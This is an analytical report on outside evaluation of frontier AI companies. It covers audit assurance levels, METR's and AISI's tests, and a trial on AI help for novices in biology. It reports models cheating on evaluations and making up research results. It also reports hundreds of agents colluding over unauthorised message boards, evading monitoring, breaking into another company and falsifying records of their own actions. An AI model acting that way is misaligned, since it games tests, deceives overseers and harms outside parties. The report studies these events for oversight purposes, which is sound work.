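At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular system. In January 2026 the paper described this as the highest level of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the organisation. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's work inside Anthropic is a step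 towards AAL-2.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the top level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. That would take far more than reading documents and interviewing staff, because auditors would need ways to check that the model, records and computers they examined were the real ones and the only ones that mattered.

Suppose an auditor reports that a company's monitoring catches dangerous behaviour by its AI agents. At AAL-1, this might mean that the monitoring worked in tests the company helped to arrange. At AAL-2, the auditor would have checked more of the evidence herself and looked at how the company used the monitoring. Under the proposal, she would also state the conditions her conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if the company changed them.

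Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but it doesn't require them to state a level. Two companies could therefore publish equally favourable summaries based on very different amounts of evidence. A common scale would let readers see the difference without studying the methods.

The scale could also become a marketing label. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies, helped write it, and a company might choose the auditor who would award a higher level for the lowest fee. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Until such a body exists, an assurance level is the auditor's own claim about their work, and readers have reason to check who chose and paid the auditor.

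## What have outside evaluators found that company tests had not?

Outside evaluators have found faults that companies had missed, but only a few clear cases are public. More often they have confirmed something a company already knew, compared models from rival companies, or shown that a result was less certain than it looked. That work is also useful, but its effect is harder to tell.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

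The clearest case is METR's March 2026 review of how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the review found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR said some would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Anthropic's own checks had missed faults, and an evaluator who tested only the finished model would probably have missed them too. It is less clear that finding them required an outsider, because an Anthropic employee with three free weeks and instructions to break the monitoring might also have found them. The number of weaknesses found also doesn't show how much safer the company became, because that depends on how serious they were and how many Anthropic repaired.

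METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot that METR was also running with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, told it how they used them, and answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do and how staff monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

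None of the four companies could have reached that conclusion about the others, because none has inside access to its rivals. METR was judging what might happen and had not seen a rogue deployment. But within four months a large group of agents at OpenAI had attacked another company without authorisation, so the warning now looks reasonable.

### Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

AISI's best-known result of 2026 mainly confirmed what a company had said about its own model. The test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before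 April 2025.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. If so, a test of one checkpoint can be out of date by the time customers get the model, even though its name hasn't changed.

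The network results alone are weak evidence of a jump. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get six or more of the nine by luck about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, but ten attempts is a small sample for a claim that many people will repeat.

Anthropic had already called Mythos Preview dangerous. When it announced the model, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Sceptics said the company was exaggerating. Companies' warnings about their own models are usually credible, but a claim about hacking skill can also serve as advertising. AISI was not selling the model, so its results were better evidence that the skill was real.

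AISI could also run the same test on a competitor's model. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10, the same as for the first Mythos checkpoint. Axios took the result to mean that defenders were losing the head start they had been promised. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models in 2025, but only after release.

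The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out that the simulated network had no active defences. A real company might have staff who notice an intruder at step five and shut the attack down. The clearest change after this result was in AISI's own tests. AISI went on to build harder simulations, which were meant to include such defences, according to The Decoder.

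### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

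OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting it up. But METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test or used a strategy that the task ruled out. METR published three estimates:

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
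|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Too long for the test to measure reliably |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten equally long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops the four cheated tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure and shorter if it counts as success.

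Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all of METR's data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Someone who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would think GPT-5.6 Sol less capable than Claude Mythos, while someone who saw only the 270-hour figure would think OpenAI had made an enormous leap. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It also warned that the wording of prompts and tasks may affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators need to publish, or at least describe, their prompts and tasks along with their scoring rules. Otherwise two honest teams could report very different results for the same model and nobody would know why.

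OpenAI also acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and made up research results, R&D World reported. METR added a comparison with other models and showed how much the cheating affected the measurement.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading systems at software and research tasks. Because its own measurement had failed, it based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the general trend in AI. This was sensible given the available evidence, but the conclusion is less independent than a reader might expect from an outside evaluation.

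OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential information and did not change the post's conclusions. But METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught some of the misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it would worry more if later models appeared to behave much better, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. METR's reassurance was reasonable in June, but in July a group of OpenAI's agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into Hugging Face.

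### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI already knew that the attack had happened and wanted outsiders to help explain it, so the investigation that followed had a different purpose from a safety test. The team of three from METR and Redwood visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August, and took no fee.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

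The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. Roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, and some had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. Many of the agents had been given an impossible task by mistake. They seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. These explanations are more useful to a company trying to prevent a repeat than the bare fact of a break-in, because the company can look for broken tasks.

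It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have worked out alone, because its own investigation was still running and the outside team's work contributed to it. The two reports came out on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. So some people at the company had already seen part of the problem, and the failure may have been in how the company responded.

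The longer visit improved the investigation. During the first two periods on site, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen this way can't show how common a behaviour was among all the agents. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much larger set, chosen by searching for agents that had used the main message board.

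To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in their data. They estimated that their transcripts contained a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. Until their third visit, they also mistook one agent's name, which appeared throughout the messages, for a project phase, and a two-day investigation would not have caught the error.

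Another limit was that the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. One agent overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The team caught those errors but expected that they had missed others. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators had to paraphrase or leave out the rest. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. They stood by their findings, but admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had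 affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Few evaluators are this frank about the pressure, though others probably feel it too.

The team did not assess much of what the public might want to know about, including OpenAI's safeguards, its repairs, how the behaviour arose in training, and a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's own systems. The day before the first visit was agreed, METR had published a list of what it thinks a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder, the list included the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. The investigators got interviews and most of the transcripts, but not access to the main model, which OpenAI says it had also closed to its own researchers.

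OpenAI made large changes to its test environments after the attack. It would probably have made most of them without METR, since it had already suffered a public failure. The outside investigation added an account of the agents' behaviour that OpenAI had not written itself.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some questions take much longer to answer than a test before release allows. In the persuasion experiments by Oxford and AISI, for example, researchers returned to participants later to see whether their opinions had lasted. Another example is a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They measured how many novices could complete a series of biology procedures, comparing a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 with a group that had only the internet.

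On the main outcome, four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

The difference is a single person, so the trial gives no sign that AI helped novices finish the work. It also can't rule out that AI helped quite a lot. The 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 7.5 percentage points either way, so the results are compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many in total as this one had.

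A trial like this is still a valuable addition to a company's question sets. A model can answer questions about laboratory work very well without enabling a beginner to do it, because the beginner may not know what to ask or may make mistakes in the physical work. A good score on a written test could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

But the models in the trial were more than half a year old when the results appeared, and companies had released stronger ones. A null result from 2025 is poor evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Such trials are most useful for measuring how well quicker tests predict real performance, so that testers can interpret those tests when a new model arrives.

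### Joint tests in ten languages

The international network of government testing bodies has published three joint exercises, which found problems with the tests as well as the models. All three used at least some models that anyone could download, so the governments didn't need a company's permission to test those.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise, in February 2025, had one strand on hacking and another on safety in ten languages. For the language strand, Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An AI model marked the answers and people checked its marking. They disagreed with it more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19% of the time in Japanese.

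In the third exercise, which tested agents in July 2025, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the marking. In most categories, it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Evaluators widely use AI to mark answers because it is cheap. If the marker is wrong a third of the time in some languages, a company could declare a model safe in those languages when it isn't. These results support the network's later advice to check a sample by hand.

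Companies may have known some of this already. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that standard safety tests rarely look for differences between languages, which suggests that many companies had not checked for them. But nobody has compared the joint results with the developers' internal ones, and it is unclear whether any developer changed a model because of the joint results.

Adan and colleagues also went through the published reports to record what each institute did. Britain and Singapore have a recorded role in all three exercises, and the other eight institutes in two:

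| Institutes | Exercises in which they ran models | Exercises they led, at least in part | Exercises in which they led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Singapore | All three | All three | All three |
| Japan and the United States | One | One | One |
| Australia | Two | None | Two |
| France | One | None | Two |
| Korea | One | None | One |
| EU AI Office | One | None | None |
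| Kenya | None | None | One |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Kenya and France were the only institutes that wrote new tasks for the third exercise without leading part of it. Kenya contributed ten tasks, which Singapore ran on its own platform and scored with its own instruments. These tasks tested for a risk that the other institutes might have overlooked, but there is no record that Kenya could rerun them on a newer model.

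Money doesn't fully explain this, because Canada is rich and has no recorded model runs either. Canada may have preferred to work on translation and analysis, and perhaps Kenya did too. Whether either had a choice can't be determined from the records. The records may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so "none" in the table means only that the reports contain no mention of any.

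The paper finds that control over design alone brings only partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the paper's definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The finding still matters in practice, because the automatic markers did worst in the languages of countries with the least control over the exercise, and native speakers were best placed to notice.

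### What a fair comparison would need

These cases can't show how much outside evaluation adds on average. Companies chose to give METR access, and those with more to hide may have refused. AISI keeps some results private. A striking discovery also gets more attention than a month of testing that finds nothing, so the public cases may make outside evaluators look more productive than they are. Secrecy could also make them look less productive, because the most serious discoveries are often ones that nobody can publish.

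Nobody has measured what would have happened without outside evaluators. A company might have found the same faults a few weeks later, or tested more carefully if it hadn't expected someone else to check.

A fair comparison of company and outside testing would start with a fixed version of a model or monitoring system. Before the outside team began, the company would give a third party a list of everything its own tests had found, and the outsiders would not see it. A second group of company employees would get the same time, access and computing as the outsiders. Without that group, no one could tell whether the outsiders found more because they were independent or because someone had done more testing. Judges who didn't know which team had reported each fault would then decide whether it was real and how serious.

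The overlap between two teams' findings also gives a rough idea of how many faults both have missed. If the first team finds *a* faults, the second finds *b*, and *m* faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

a × b / m

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some of the animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many faults an AI system has. If a company finds 20 faults, outsiders find 15, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The two teams have found 25 of these between them, so about five remain.

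The formula assumes that the teams' chances of finding a fault are unrelated. If the teams think alike, the estimate will be too low. A few company employees could check for this by planting known faults and counting how many each team finds, although this only covers the kinds of fault they think to plant.

The comparison would also have to track what the company did about each reported fault. Finding a fault is of little use if the company never repairs it, and a false alarm wastes its engineers' time. The comparison would also have to count the drawbacks of outside testing, including accidents like the one AISI had with its own agents in the summer of 2026.

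The strongest study design would choose at random what outsiders test. This would be hard to do with frontier models, because there are so few that collecting enough might take years. But a single large company may have dozens of monitoring systems and test environments. It could let outsiders examine a random half, give its own staff the same time on the other half, and compare the serious faults found and repaired in each half over the following six months.
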